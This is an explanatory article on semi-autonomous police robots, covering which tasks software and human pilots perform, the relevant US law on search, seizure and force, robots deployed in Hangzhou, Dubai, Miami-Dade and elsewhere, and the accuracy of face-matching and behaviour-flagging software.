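# Semi-autonomous police robots with human pilots: what the robot does alone and what the pilot decides

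## What is a semi-autonomous police robot with a human pilot?

A semi-autonomous police robot does some police tasks without human input and leaves others to a human operator, the pilot. In one arrangement, the robot patrols by itself and alerts people to anything that looks suspicious, while the pilot controls it remotely during any encounter and decides whether to search someone, detain them or use force. Robots that do at least part of this already patrol public places in China and some American cities, as the law professor Matthew Tokson reported in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025).

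Ordinary patrol suits this split. In *Automated Policing* (2018), Elizabeth Joh, another law professor, drew on half a century of research to describe patrol as long stretches of boredom with brief moments of possible danger. Arrests are infrequent, and officers spend much of a shift driving around, directing traffic and settling disputes without using the law. A machine could do much of the driving and watching, and a pilot could handle the dangerous minutes from a room the suspect cannot reach.

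### One imagined shift

At 1:40 in the morning, a wheeled robot is driving a set route through a residential district of an American city. It steers round a rubbish bin and waits for a cyclist. Nobody is watching its video. Its cameras then pick up a man walking along a row of parked cars and pulling at the door handles. The robot's software matches his movements to a pattern its makers labelled suspicious, so the robot stops and sends an alert, or flag, to a control room.

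A police officer in the control room opens the video feed, sees the man try a fifth handle and takes the controls. This transfer of control from the software to the pilot, or later back again, is called the handover. The pilot gives their name and police department through the loudspeaker and asks the man what he is doing. He answers that he has borrowed his sister's car and cannot find it. The pilot can let him go, order him to wait for officers, ask to see inside his bag or, if the robot has the equipment, physically hold him.

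The shift contains seven functions, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Function | In the imagined shift | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | The robot follows its route and avoids obstacles | Software |
| Watching | Cameras and microphones record the street | Software |
| Flagging | The software classes the man's behaviour as suspicious and alerts the control room | Software |
| Questioning | The pilot speaks to the man through the robot | Pilot |
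| Searching | The pilot has the man open his bag in front of the camera | Pilot |
| Detaining | The pilot orders the man to stay, or parks the robot across his path | Pilot |
| Using force | The pilot grips the man with the robot's arm, or shocks him | Pilot |

Searching, detaining and using force are the coercive functions. Questioning is not coercive in itself, since a person can usually decline to answer and walk away, but the pilot in this example takes over before it begins. An early handover is useful because a conversation with the police can quickly become a detention, and because people ought to know whom they are talking to. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that drafts model rules for police, takes a similar view. Under the rules in its *Accountability*, only human operators would hold two-way conversations through a robot, and they would begin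 by identifying themselves and their agency. Software could still steer round obstacles, but people would decide where the robot patrols and how it deals with anyone it meets.

Some robot actions don't fit neatly into the table. Tokson describes Chinese patrol robots that scan faces for wanted people and, when they find a match, follow the person until police arrive. Following combines moving and watching, but the person being followed may not feel free to go anywhere. A traffic robot in Shenzhen comes close to giving orders. According to Shenzhen Government Online, it automatically detects e-bike riders without helmets, whistles at them and makes corrective gestures.

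Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) goes further with a hypothetical autonomous police vehicle that briefly detains someone suspicious so that an officer miles away can question him. The officer gets involved only after the vehicle has stopped the man, so a machine has coerced someone without a human decision in that particular case, which is called autonomous coercion. Both examples involve a remote human, but they differ in whether that person decides before or after the detention begins.

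### Levels of autonomy

Joh defines a robot as a machine that collects information, processes it and uses it to act upon the world. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses much the same "sense-think-act" definition. This definition covers both a bomb-disposal machine on tracks and a self-driving car, but it doesn't specify how much of the work a human does. Engineers and lawyers describe the human's share using a scale with three main positions.

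In a remote-controlled (or teleoperated) robot, a human operator controls every function over a data link. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, point out that this is demanding, because the operator has to watch the video constantly while driving the motors and steering round obstacles. A remote-controlled robot can be used with any level of force. In July 2016, Dallas police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, which could not make decisions of its own, and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

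A semi-autonomous robot performs some functions itself, often low-level ones, while a human keeps high-level control. In the simplest case, the operator picks a destination and the robot finds its way there. Schneider and Wildermuth also describe a more advanced mode in which a robot searches a bounded area, then stops and alerts its operator when it finds what it is looking for. They were writing about rescue robots, and in 2016 they knew of this mode only in experimental systems. The flag and handover in the imagined shift follow the same sequence, but a survivor in the rubble is a far better defined target than a suspicious person.

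A fully autonomous robot completes its mission without human intervention once someone has set it. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, reserves the term for machines that can also adjust their behaviour as circumstances change. At the other two levels in Sinclair's scheme, a human is "in the loop". Strictly, this means the machine cannot take a given action until a human approves or performs it.

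Sinclair draws the line between robot and human at the point where someone would use armed force. In his example, an officer arrives at a domestic violence call and launches a small drone from the boot of her car. The drone keeps the best distance from her by itself, while a colleague at the station watches its video and can deploy whatever tools it carries. This line is workable for weapons, but it doesn't settle whether the robot or the human decides to search or detain someone. Suppose the robot in the imagined shift had parked itself across the man's path, based only on its software's output, and kept him there until officers came. It would have detained him while staying on the robot's side of Sinclair's line, because it used no weapon.

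The deeper trouble with the three labels is that they describe whole machines. Isaacs and colleagues observe that a single robot might need remote control for some tasks, navigate under human supervision in others and patrol unsupervised in still others. They also describe arrangements that fall between the labels:

- In assisted teleoperation a human steers, but the robot intervenes to some extent, for example by avoiding a collision.
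- In supervisory control a human sends the robot somewhere, monitors its progress and can override it.
- In executive control a human gives the robot only a high-level goal, such as patrolling a district, and the robot carries it out.

The robot in the imagined shift passes through several of these in a few minutes. It patrols under executive control. After the handover the pilot steers, perhaps while the software still keeps the wheels off the kerb. If the pilot uses the arm to hold the man, that decision is entirely human, even if software helps to close the gripper. Because the robot is autonomous when it patrols but piloted when it uses force, a rule about it has to name the function the rule governs. Tokson writes that semi-autonomous police robots operate without human input most of the time. That may be true even of a robot whose pilot makes every coercive decision, because coercion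 takes up very little time on most shifts.

Isaacs and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how to define autonomy, and even about whether regulators should consider how autonomous a robot is. Describing autonomy separately for each function makes clear which decision people disagree about, though it does not settle the disagreement.

### An early example: the AnBot

China's National Defense University developed the AnBot, an early robot with this division built in. It appeared at a technology fair in Chongqing in April 2016. The robot was cone-shaped, stood 1.49 metres tall, weighed 78 kilograms and patrolled at about one kilometre an hour, according to TIME's *China Has Launched the Robocops You Have Been Waiting For*. By September it was working at Shenzhen airport. It could patrol autonomously and recharge itself, and it had an electric riot fork, according to Beijing Review's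 *First Security Robot in Service* (2016).

Joh wrote in 2016 that the AnBot could patrol independently but needed a remote operator's command to grab people with its mechanical arm or use its "electrically charged riot control tool". Nextgov's *Chinese Government Unveils ‘Security Robot’ to Squelch Riots* (2016) likewise reported that the electric weapon was not one of the robot's autonomous functions and that a monitoring team had to activate it. Joh, TIME and Nextgov all drew on People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, so their agreement is good evidence of what the makers announced but weaker evidence of what operators did in practice.

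Accounts of the functions in the middle of the table are less uniform. Popular Science's *China Debuts Anbot, The Police Robot* said the machine could recognise illegal activity, identify fugitives and choose where to patrol by itself. A radio report from the following year, WOSU Public Media's *New Robot Patrols Chinese Airport* (2017), also mentioned facial recognition, but described the robot as photographing travellers' faces and sending the pictures to people for analysis. The robot is flagging suspects if its software picks them out, but only taking pictures if people do that by examining the photographs. By contrast, the published descriptions left the command to use force with a human.

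### The American law of search, seizure and force

The legal terms below come from US law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. It applies to the police and others who act for the state, so it limits what a police department's robot and its pilot may do, but ordinarily not what a security robot may do when a shopping centre runs it for itself.

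In Sinclair's summary, a **search** is an attempt by government agents to find evidence of crime in a place or object where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Homes and closed bags qualify. People generally have no such expectation about what they do in full view on a public street, so a patrolling robot can usually film them there without any particular justification. Lawyers dispute how far this holds when cameras track someone for weeks.

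Police **seize** a person when they restrain that person's freedom to leave, either physically or by an order that the person obeys. Arrests and much shorter stops are both seizures. The most common example is a traffic stop. Police may compel a driver to stop if they suspect the driver of breaking the law, and Joh notes in *Automated Seizures* that the stop sometimes leads to further investigation, searches and arrest.

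**Reasonable suspicion and probable cause.** The further police go, the more justification they need. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts, not just a hunch, suggesting that the person is involved in crime. Arrests and most searches require probable cause, a higher standard. The facts must show a fair probability that the person has committed a crime, or that the place to be searched contains evidence of one. Police must also get a warrant from a judge before many searches. Courts allow exceptions for emergencies, such as a threat to life, and for evidence in plain view of an officer who has a right to be there.

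A frisk is a pat-down of someone's outer clothing for weapons. It requires only reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous, because its purpose is to protect the officer.

**Objective reasonableness** is the test for police use of force. Courts ask whether a reasonable officer on the scene, in the same situation, could have used that force, and they disregard the real officer's motives. They allow for split-second judgements and try not to reason from hindsight, so an officer can be mistaken and still have acted lawfully. An officer may use deadly force when a suspect poses a threat of serious physical harm to the officer or others. The same general test covers less-lethal force, meaning force not meant to kill, such as tear gas, electric shock or pinning a person down. Joh cites at least 48 people who died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, so "less-lethal"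 is a better term than "non-lethal".

The man by the parked cars could pass through all of these categories in a few minutes. While he is free to leave, the pilot needs no justification for talking to him. Once the pilot orders him to stay and he obeys, the police have seized him and need reasonable suspicion. Trying five car door handles in a row at that hour would probably be enough. An arrest would require more, such as a neighbour reporting a laptop missing from her car while the man has one like it under his arm. If the pilot used the robot's arm to hold him, a court would judge that force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene. This test assumes an officer who is physically present and can get hurt, but the pilot is somewhere else and out of danger.

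### Two questions about the line

Software handles patrol, and a human pilot handles coercion. This division assumes that a robot can move, watch and flag without doing much to anybody, and that the serious decisions start with the pilot. That assumption is open to question, because the pilot sees the man by the cars only because software picked him out, and sees him as a suspect from the start. If the flag largely determines what happens next, software has already made much of the decision to stop him.

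The other question is whether human pilots will keep making the decisions about force. When the manufacturer iRobot partnered with the maker of the Taser, one of its vice-presidents ruled out ever giving a robot the ability to use force on its own. Joh commented that policy, not technology, dictated that limit, and a police department or vendor can change a policy. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, treats force by fully autonomous police robots as "an entirely separate issue" from force under remote control, but the two stay separate only while a pilot is really making the decisions. Pilots can lose that role even if no rule changes, if they have too little time to judge what they see or get into the habit of approving whatever the software flags.

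## Which police robots now in use divide the work this way?

The robot in the imagined shift patrols and flags problems on its own, and a pilot then uses it to question, search and hold someone from a distance. In police forces today, these abilities are mostly split between separate machines. Patrol robots detect suspects or violations but have no equipment for restraining anyone, so officers respond in person. Tactical robots can open doors, snatch weapons and release tear gas, but a human steers them throughout. Drones that answer emergency calls fall between the two. Many fly themselves to the scene before a pilot takes over, but once there they only observe.

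In the table below, "pilot" means a human acting through the machine and "officers" means police who come in person.

| Machine | Navigation | Detection | Alert | Speech | Search | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR2 patrol robot, Dubai | Software | Software | Software | Not reported | Officers | Officers |
| T2 traffic robot, Hangzhou | Software | Software | Software, after three warnings | Software | Officers | Officers |
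| PUG patrol car, Miami-Dade | Officer at the wheel; software planned | Software | Software | Tablet app | Officers | Officers |
| Knightscope K5, New York subway, 2023 | Software, seldom used | Cameras | Help button | Not reported | Officers | Officers |
| Spot robot dog | Pilot, with software for balance and mapping | Pilot | None needed | Pilot, if it has a speaker | Pilot | Maker forbids weapons |
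| Bomb-disposal robots | Pilot | Pilot | None needed | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Emergency-call drones | Software to the scene, then pilot | Pilot | Emergency caller or gunshot sensor | Not reported | Pilot looks, officers search | Officers |

Most of these entries rely on statements by police forces and manufacturers. Outside observers have seen few of the robots in use, and what they saw did not always match those statements.

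### Patrol robots that call officers

The fullest accounts come from Hangzhou, in eastern China, where traffic police deployed 15 robots on 1 May 2026 at junctions around the West Lake scenic area and the main shopping districts. The robot, the T2, is made by a local firm, SUPCON Information. It is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms, rolls on four wheels and gives the standard police traffic signals with its arms. *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, a Reuters report in The Standard, cites a SUPCON manager as saying that the robots move between preset positions without remote control. Police teams can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

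The robot's cameras and radar detect riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal. According to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), the robot then addresses the offender by their clothing, for example as "the gentleman in black", and asks them to correct the mistake. If three reminders fail, the system files the evidence and sends it to an early warning centre run by the traffic police. According to Popa's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026), a human there decides what to do next, and the robot cannot fine or detain anyone.

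The software therefore flags a violation to a human only after it has detected the violation, spoken to the rider and determined that the rider has not complied. Officers presumably never hear about most of the people the robots correct. The robots also use a large language model to talk with tourists who want directions. The Policing Project's model rules for American police would allow only a human to hold such conversations.

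In late June, People's Daily Online reported more than 25,000 warnings. In August, SUPCON told Reuters the total was more than 170,000, and by mid-September the police's own count had passed 230,000. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported that the police had also counted more than 11,000 services to the public and said the workload of officers at key junctions in peak hours had fallen by 30 to 50 per cent.

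The June figure from People's Daily Online, 647.7 hours of total service by the squad since 1 May, seems too low for the robots' daily schedule. 骆 and 李 (2026) report in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, a local newspaper article, that each robot is on duty from 7:30 in the morning to 6:30 in the evening and works more than nine hours a day on average, allowing for a midday recharge. Fifteen robots on that schedule would pass the June total in five days. Either they worked far less at first, or the June figure covers only the opening holiday.

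Evidence that the robots change behaviour is weaker. SUPCON says the robots helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stop-line crossing by more than 40 per cent, and that they recognise violations with over 95 per cent accuracy. Reuters could not verify the company's figures, and the Hangzhou police did not respond to its request for comment. Showing that the robots caused the fall would also require a comparison with similar junctions that had no robots.

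One morning in September, the reporters 骆 and 李 heard a robot at a junction tell a man in grey to move back behind the stop line and a woman in orange to cross quickly. The People's Daily reporter watched a rider obey a robot immediately. Police officers were there to explain the machine in both cases, so the accounts are brief and friendly, but they confirm that software gives instructions to the public on real streets.

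The T2 patrols only a small area that its makers know well. Within it, the robot can turn, plan a route between posts, stop for obstacles and wait for the signal at a crossing. Before a recent upgrade, it faced one way and missed whatever happened on the other sides of the junction. SUPCON says nearly 50 such robots work in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects almost 200 by the end of 2026. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) describes another traffic robot that issues warnings at a busy junction with no officer on site.

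Dubai's DPR2 is closer to the robot in the imagined shift, because it looks for crime as well as traffic violations. Dubai Police developed the four-wheeled electric vehicle with the robotics firm Micropolis and showed an upgraded version at the World Police Summit in November 2026. It drives itself, compares faces and number plates with those of wanted people and vehicles, and looks for street fights, thefts and people carrying blades. A police engineer told Gulf News that when the robot detects something, it alerts the police Operations Room and officers take over. The state news agency WAM wrote that the robot is there to "reduce human intervention in routine tasks" (*Dubai Police showcases advanced security technologies at World Police Summit 2026*, 2026).

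How much the DPR2 does outside exhibitions is unclear. In May 2026, a Micropolis representative was still describing patrols that Dubai Police were preparing to launch, according to *شرطة دبي تستعد لإطلاق دوريات ذكية ذاتية القيادة* (2026) from Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state outlet. In November, Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveils smart traffic systems, AI and robotic patrols* (2026), also reporting from an exhibition, described a robot with a direct link to police operations rooms. Neither account gives the number of robots on the streets or of alerts they have sent, and without those numbers nobody can tell how often the flags are right.

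The Micropolis representative also described two related models. One, for residential districts, would flag behaviour such as suspicious running late at night. The other, for desert and rough ground, would carry a drone that takes off automatically to follow people the robot cannot reach. If the drone works that way, the software would launch it in response to its own flag before anyone in the operations room had checked that flag.

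### Two American trials

For half of 2023, a Knightscope K5 patrol robot stood in New York's Times Square subway station. The robot, about 1.5 metres tall and 180 kilograms, had cameras and a button that people could press for help. Observers rarely saw it leave its charging pad or go anywhere without a human beside it, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, although Mayor Eric Adams promised a machine that would work with "no bathroom breaks, no meal breaks". Some observers pointed out that the station already had surveillance cameras.

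The city did not use the robot again after the trial. Governing gives no official reason, but the observers' complaints suggest it was dropped because it needed an escort, which took up the human time it was meant to save.

Miami-Dade County in Florida has tried a self-driving patrol car, the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle (PUG). It is a 2022 Ford Explorer with added sensors, number-plate recognition, thermal cameras and a drone. Policing Lab, a local non-profit, donated it. The car launched on 1 October 2025, and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office (2025) said in its newsletter that no other American law enforcement agency had formally deployed an autonomous patrol car before.

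Almost four months later, the same office said the car was "not yet active in the field", according to WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026). During the trial, it would go out only in limited scenarios with a trained officer behind the wheel, and it could not pull over a vehicle or issue a ticket. Jalopnik's *Miami's New Self-Driving Police Car Can't Actually Do Any Policing* compared the car's usefulness to that of a parked police car.

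According to the launch release on Business Wire, a 12-month trial would measure response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust. The car would join the Community Affairs Bureau and appear at public events. Those appearances can help measure trust, but they cannot show whether the car improves response times or deters burglars.

Those twelve months ended in October 2026, and the Sheriff's Office does not appear to have published any results. Its spokesperson had said by January that the trial had no set end date. In Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026), Policing Lab's managing partner, Sean Malinowski, gave a slower schedule of six months of community events followed by six months to a year on a closed circuit with a safety driver. On that schedule, the car would finish the closed-circuit tests between October 2026 and April 2027, and would not have patrolled a street without a driver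 before then.

Malinowski has also said that the car could provide about 8,000 hours of patrol a year at roughly a third of the cost of an officer in a vehicle, and that he believes it can deter 20 to 30 per cent of crime where it patrols. These are projections, but *When the patrol car drives itself*, an essay by Cardona, a police captain, treats the car as already deployed and says that it "has demonstrated the potential benefits" of such a unit. Wardwell and Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* that the police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are also considering driverless cars, which would follow preset routes downtown and stream video to the department's crime centre.

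### Robots that a human steers throughout

American bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and the machines became much more common in the early 2000s. Many came from the armed forces through a federal programme that passes military equipment to police. A typical robot runs on tracks or wheels and has cameras, an arm and sometimes a loudspeaker. Its operator controls every movement.

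Police have used these robots, which were built for bomb disposal, on people. In 2016, Los Angeles County deputies used a robot's claw to take a gun from a suspect. Police used robots to apply force in Dallas that same year and in Lubbock, Texas, in 2024. In all three cases, officers decided who the suspect was before they sent the robot in, so software flags played no part.

Spot, a four-legged robot from the American firm Boston Dynamics, can climb stairs that many tracked machines cannot. Boston Dynamics says more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) in the US and Canada use it, according to a late 2025 Bloomberg article that HuffPost Greece reproduced. Tech Policy Lab's *Robot dogs have role in thoughtful policing, Co-Director says* (2025) gives a figure of around 60 departments in the United States alone, but it summarises the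 same article, so it does not confirm the count.

An earlier brief, the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, found only a handful of American agencies with a robot dog of any make. Even 60 is a small share of the thousands of American police departments. There seems to be no national count of bomb-disposal robots for comparison.

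Price helps explain the small numbers. Spot starts at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of their two, including extras. Houston has three and Las Vegas has one. A department that buys a robot may also not use it. Police in Honolulu left a $150,000 robot dog idle for three years, according to Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics*.

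The operator guides Spot with a tablet while watching live video, and software handles balance, navigation and mapping. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in Spot, which was unarmed, to corner him, then used tear gas. The trooper who operated the robot told Bloomberg that the suspect was stunned to see it.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, will soon own Spots as well. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reported that the agency's funding document set aside up to $2 million for robots that staff would "remotely operate" for inspection and hazard assessment. Later contracting records show a $1.3 million deal for four robots and accessories, to be bought within six months, according to Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s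 plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*. ICE already owns a smaller tactical robot, which cost about $78,000 and can deploy smoke bombs.

An official said that the Spots would not make arrests, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts*. Boston Dynamics told Scripps News that it was false to suggest the robots would support immigrant detentions or deportations. The contracting records cast some doubt on the company's statement. They mention tunnels at the border and other dangerous places, but also a five-foot arm that can look on top of closets and bunk beds, which is a form of searching, whoever makes any arrest afterwards. ICE has not said where it will use the robots or how it will train their operators.

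### Drones that fly to emergency calls

Police drones are the most routine example of a handover. In programmes that American police call "drone as first responder", a drone waits in a rooftop dock and takes off when an emergency call comes in. New York's drones fly autonomously to selected priority calls and stream video to the phones of officers on their way, according to Fernández in *Called 911?*. The pilot's role is larger in St. Louis, where department pilots operate two drones. Within hours of the programme's approval, the drones joined a search for a missing boy, who was found by an officer on the ground.

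Police in Chula Vista, California, have flown more than 25,000 drone missions since 2018 and say a drone arrives in about 97 seconds. Orlando's police flew drones more than 900 times in about eight months of testing, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). Dubai has a similar network of drone stations that covers half of the emirate's urban areas.

Patrol robots flag people on their own, whereas drones usually fly to places where a member of the public has asked for help. Gunshot detectors, which some cities use, are an exception. New York's drones respond to alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones with software that detects gunfire. One software system raises the alert and another flies the drone, and a person first judges the scene from the drone's video.

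A drone can also prevent an encounter by showing that officers aren't needed. Cincinnati had 25 drones covering about 90 per cent of the city by March 2026. Their operators listen to emergency calls as they come in, and sometimes see from the drone that the crashed cars have gone or that someone has already cleared the road. The department's chief of staff said in Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* that officers turned out not to be needed on 21 per cent of calls. The drone maker Skydio sponsored the session at which she spoke, and the figure does not show how often a drone operator wrongly called officers off.

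The drone's role ends with providing video. As Brandon Henderson, a criminal defence lawyer in Ohio, told Fernández, it "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient."

### Whether one machine does both

None of the machines in the table both patrols on its own and lets a human pilot use force. The AnBot, which has an electric fork that an operator triggers remotely, is the clearest design that does both, but the descriptions of it at work date from 2016 and 2017 and don't make clear whether an operator ever used the fork on anyone.

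Among the newer machines, Miami-Dade's car may come nearest to this division of work. In a later phase, software would steer and brake the car on fixed routes, and an on-duty deputy could take over the driving remotely. The deputy would have no way to hold anyone with the car. It has a booking station with an identity-card reader, but that is for use after a deputy makes an arrest in the ordinary way.

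Boston Dynamics' Spot suggests that little engineering may separate autonomous patrol from piloted police work. At a private stadium in Atlanta, a security robot built on the company's hardware patrols 11 acres by itself in half-hour shifts, with face and number-plate recognition. A Massachusetts trooper steers the company's robot manually at an armed standoff. A police force could in principle let one Spot patrol by itself, then have a pilot use it to block someone's path, without adding a weapon.

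Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, contractually forbids customers to use the robot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate people, and reserves the right to shut down a robot that an agency has weaponised. Whether cornering a hostage-taker counts as intimidation is open to interpretation. In a report republished by NHPR, the radio station WBUR said the company did not answer its questions about what happens when a customer breaks the terms.

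Detection software is also starting to appear in robots that humans steer. Nottinghamshire Police in England arranged a three-month trial of a £24,000 robot dog for armed sieges and building searches. An operator controls it from up to a kilometre away and can speak through its loudspeaker, while an AI camera looks for handguns, knives, bats and hammers. The pilot of such a robot would receive flags during an encounter and might have to act on them at once. With the patrol robots now on show or on duty, by contrast, the person who acts on a flag is usually an officer who goes to the spot and can see the suspect directly.

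## How does a robot on patrol decide that something is suspicious?

A patrol robot's software looks for patterns that people have chosen in advance. Some are entries on a list, such as a wanted person's face or a stolen car's number plate. Others are behaviours, such as fighting or trying car doors. The software scores how well the camera image fits each pattern and sends a flag if the score passes a threshold. A flag doesn't establish that anyone has committed a crime.

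### From camera image to flag

The software receives an image as a grid of pixels and has to find the people and objects in it. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article about the camera centres of American police departments, explains this with the example of a dark door in a white wall. The contrast between dark and light pixels marks the door's edges. The software compares the arrangement of those edges with patterns it learned from many example pictures, often ones that people had labelled "door". In a street scene, it does the same for every car, cyclist and dog in every frame.

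The software's training examples limit what it can recognise. If they include bicycles but no motorcycles or scooters, the software may confuse the three. Movement, changing light and odd angles all make recognition harder. A patrol robot's cameras also move, so both the background and the people shift in the image.

Once the software has picked out a vehicle or a face, it can check it against a list. For a vehicle, it reads the number plate and looks it up in a police database. For a face, it converts the image into a set of numbers, called a faceprint, and calculates how similar it is to the faceprints on a watchlist of people the police want to find. Two pictures of the same person rarely give identical numbers, so the result is a similarity score rather than a yes or no.

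Developers can train software to recognise suspicious behaviour, which can't be checked against a list, by using videos of fights or shop robberies. The software then scores new footage by how closely it resembles those videos. They can also program it to recognise anything unusual for a place, such as movement in a normally empty park at two in the morning. Isaacs and colleagues mention security robots with much simpler rules, which detect an open window or a person in a restricted area.

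*Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers* (Reid, 2017) describes the Knightscope K5 as learning to distinguish suspicious activities from normal ones. But comparing an activity with normal ones measures how unusual it is, and most unusual things people do on a street are legal.

Someone has to set the score at which the robot alerts a human. This threshold does not carry over from one product to another. Essex Police in England used live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above so that false matches would be equally rare across demographic groups. Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from tests of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

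When a score passes the threshold, the robot sends a flag. Its contents affect how well a human can check it. A face-match flag can show the watchlist photograph next to the camera image, but a flag about conduct can show only a clip and the software's label for it, such as "vehicle tampering".

### Matches and judgements

A face match is either right or wrong, and officers can find out which by checking who the person is. The list may also be out of date, for example because a court withdrew the warrant that morning, but that is a separate error from mistaking one person for another.

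There is often no clear answer to whether a flag for suspicious conduct was correct. The man in the imagined shift tried five car door handles. The software may have classified his movements correctly even if he was only looking for his sister's car. An engineer could count the flag as correct because the man really was pulling at handles, but the man would call it a mistake. A police officer might say that any competent patrol would have wanted to look at him, whatever his reason.

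Machine learning researchers would say deciding what is suspicious has no agreed ground truth, meaning no independent set of correct answers for scoring the software. Developers can instead score it against the labels people gave to the training videos, but then a high score means only that the software agrees with those people.

Whether two people are fighting comes closer to having a right answer, although *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* notes that it takes context to tell an assault from a loving bear hug, which makes behaviour matching more prone to error. One of the planned Dubai patrol models would flag people running late at night, even though that is not an offence in itself.

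Past policing can also shape the patterns. Isaacs and colleagues imagine a robot that enforces traffic law in the neighbourhoods where it predicts most violations. If the predictions come from existing enforcement records, the robot will patrol where officers chose to work before, which may not be where most violations happen.

### How accurate the software is

Face matching has by far the best evidence. Two British studies published in March 2026 show how much the result depends on the test. Both examined software that Essex Police had been using, made by the Israeli company Corsight.

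The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software with a watchlist of 18,000 images. The software detected 89 per cent of the people on the list and falsely matched about 1 in 5,700 of the others. With a watchlist of 1,800 images, the detection rate stayed the same and false matches fell to about 1 in 57,000, presumably because each face was compared with a tenth as many images.

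In one experiment in the University of Cambridge study, paid actors played the people on the watchlist. At the threshold Essex Police used, the system identified only 50.7 per cent of them, though wrong identifications were extremely rare. According to Biometric Update, that threshold was 55. The laboratory also reported results at 55, so the threshold alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of results.

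Conditions on the street may explain more of it. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) notes that accuracy now reaches 99.95 per cent in standard evaluations, but with clear, still images. On a street, people wear sunglasses and masks, turn their heads and walk through patchy light. A robot on night patrol would face most of these problems at once.

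Police forces have reported low error rates for live facial recognition as a share of all faces scanned. Greater Manchester Police reported one misidentification in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. In Western Australia, police scanned more than 905,000 faces during a 2026 trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The force reported an error rate of 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. About 4 per cent of the alerts were wrong, and this figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to stop a person the software has flagged.

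Results were much worse in earlier trials by London's Metropolitan Police, where an independent review could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. These counts from real streets don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows how many walked past.

**Differences between groups.** In the laboratory test, detection ranged from 94 per cent for Black men to 86 per cent for white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Cambridge researchers found a significant difference in the same direction, and the system was also better at identifying men than women. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said that a Black offender who walked past the cameras was therefore more likely to be identified, and that this warranted further investigation. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports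 that the force had suspended its deployments by the time of an official audit in November 2025.

For people who are not on the list, false matches matter more than those differences. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026), most algorithms are more likely to misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin, although the most accurate ones show very small differences between groups in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three people whom Detroit police are known to have arrested after false matches are Black. The choice of product therefore matters a great deal, and a good result for one does not show that another is accurate.

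Reading a number plate is simpler than matching a face, but mistakes can be just as serious. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint*, says plate-reader errors have led to innocent people being jailed or held at gunpoint. Even a correct reading identifies only the car and not who is driving it.

There seem to be no comparable independent tests of weapon detection or behaviour analysis in patrol robots. Gulf News describes the "predictive behavioural analysis" in Dubai's DPR2 but gives no error rates. SUPCON's accuracy claim for its Hangzhou traffic robots covers only traffic violations, which are far easier to define than suspicious conduct. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are missed violations and how many are false accusations.

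Knightscope said that its K5 robots in Huntington Park, California, cut crime reports by 46 per cent and raised arrests by 27 per cent. Isaacs and colleagues are sceptical, partly because the city's police chief admitted there were not many examples of arrests made because of the robot. Even if the figures were accurate, they would not show how many of the robot's alerts were correct.

### Why most flags can be wrong

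Software with a low error rate can still send mostly false flags if the people it is looking for are rare. In a hypothetical example, a robot passes 10,000 people, 5 of whom are wanted. Its software detects 99 per cent of wanted people and falsely matches 0.5 per cent of everyone else, so it would flag about 5 wanted people and 50 others.

- Among the 5 wanted people, it flags 4.95 on average, or about 5.
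- Among the other 9,995 people, it flags about 50.

The robot sends about 55 flags, of which about 5, or 9 per cent, are right. A pilot who took "99 per cent" to mean that each flag was almost certainly correct would be wrong about ten times in eleven. On a street with only one wanted person among the 10,000, about 2 per cent of the same software's flags would be right.

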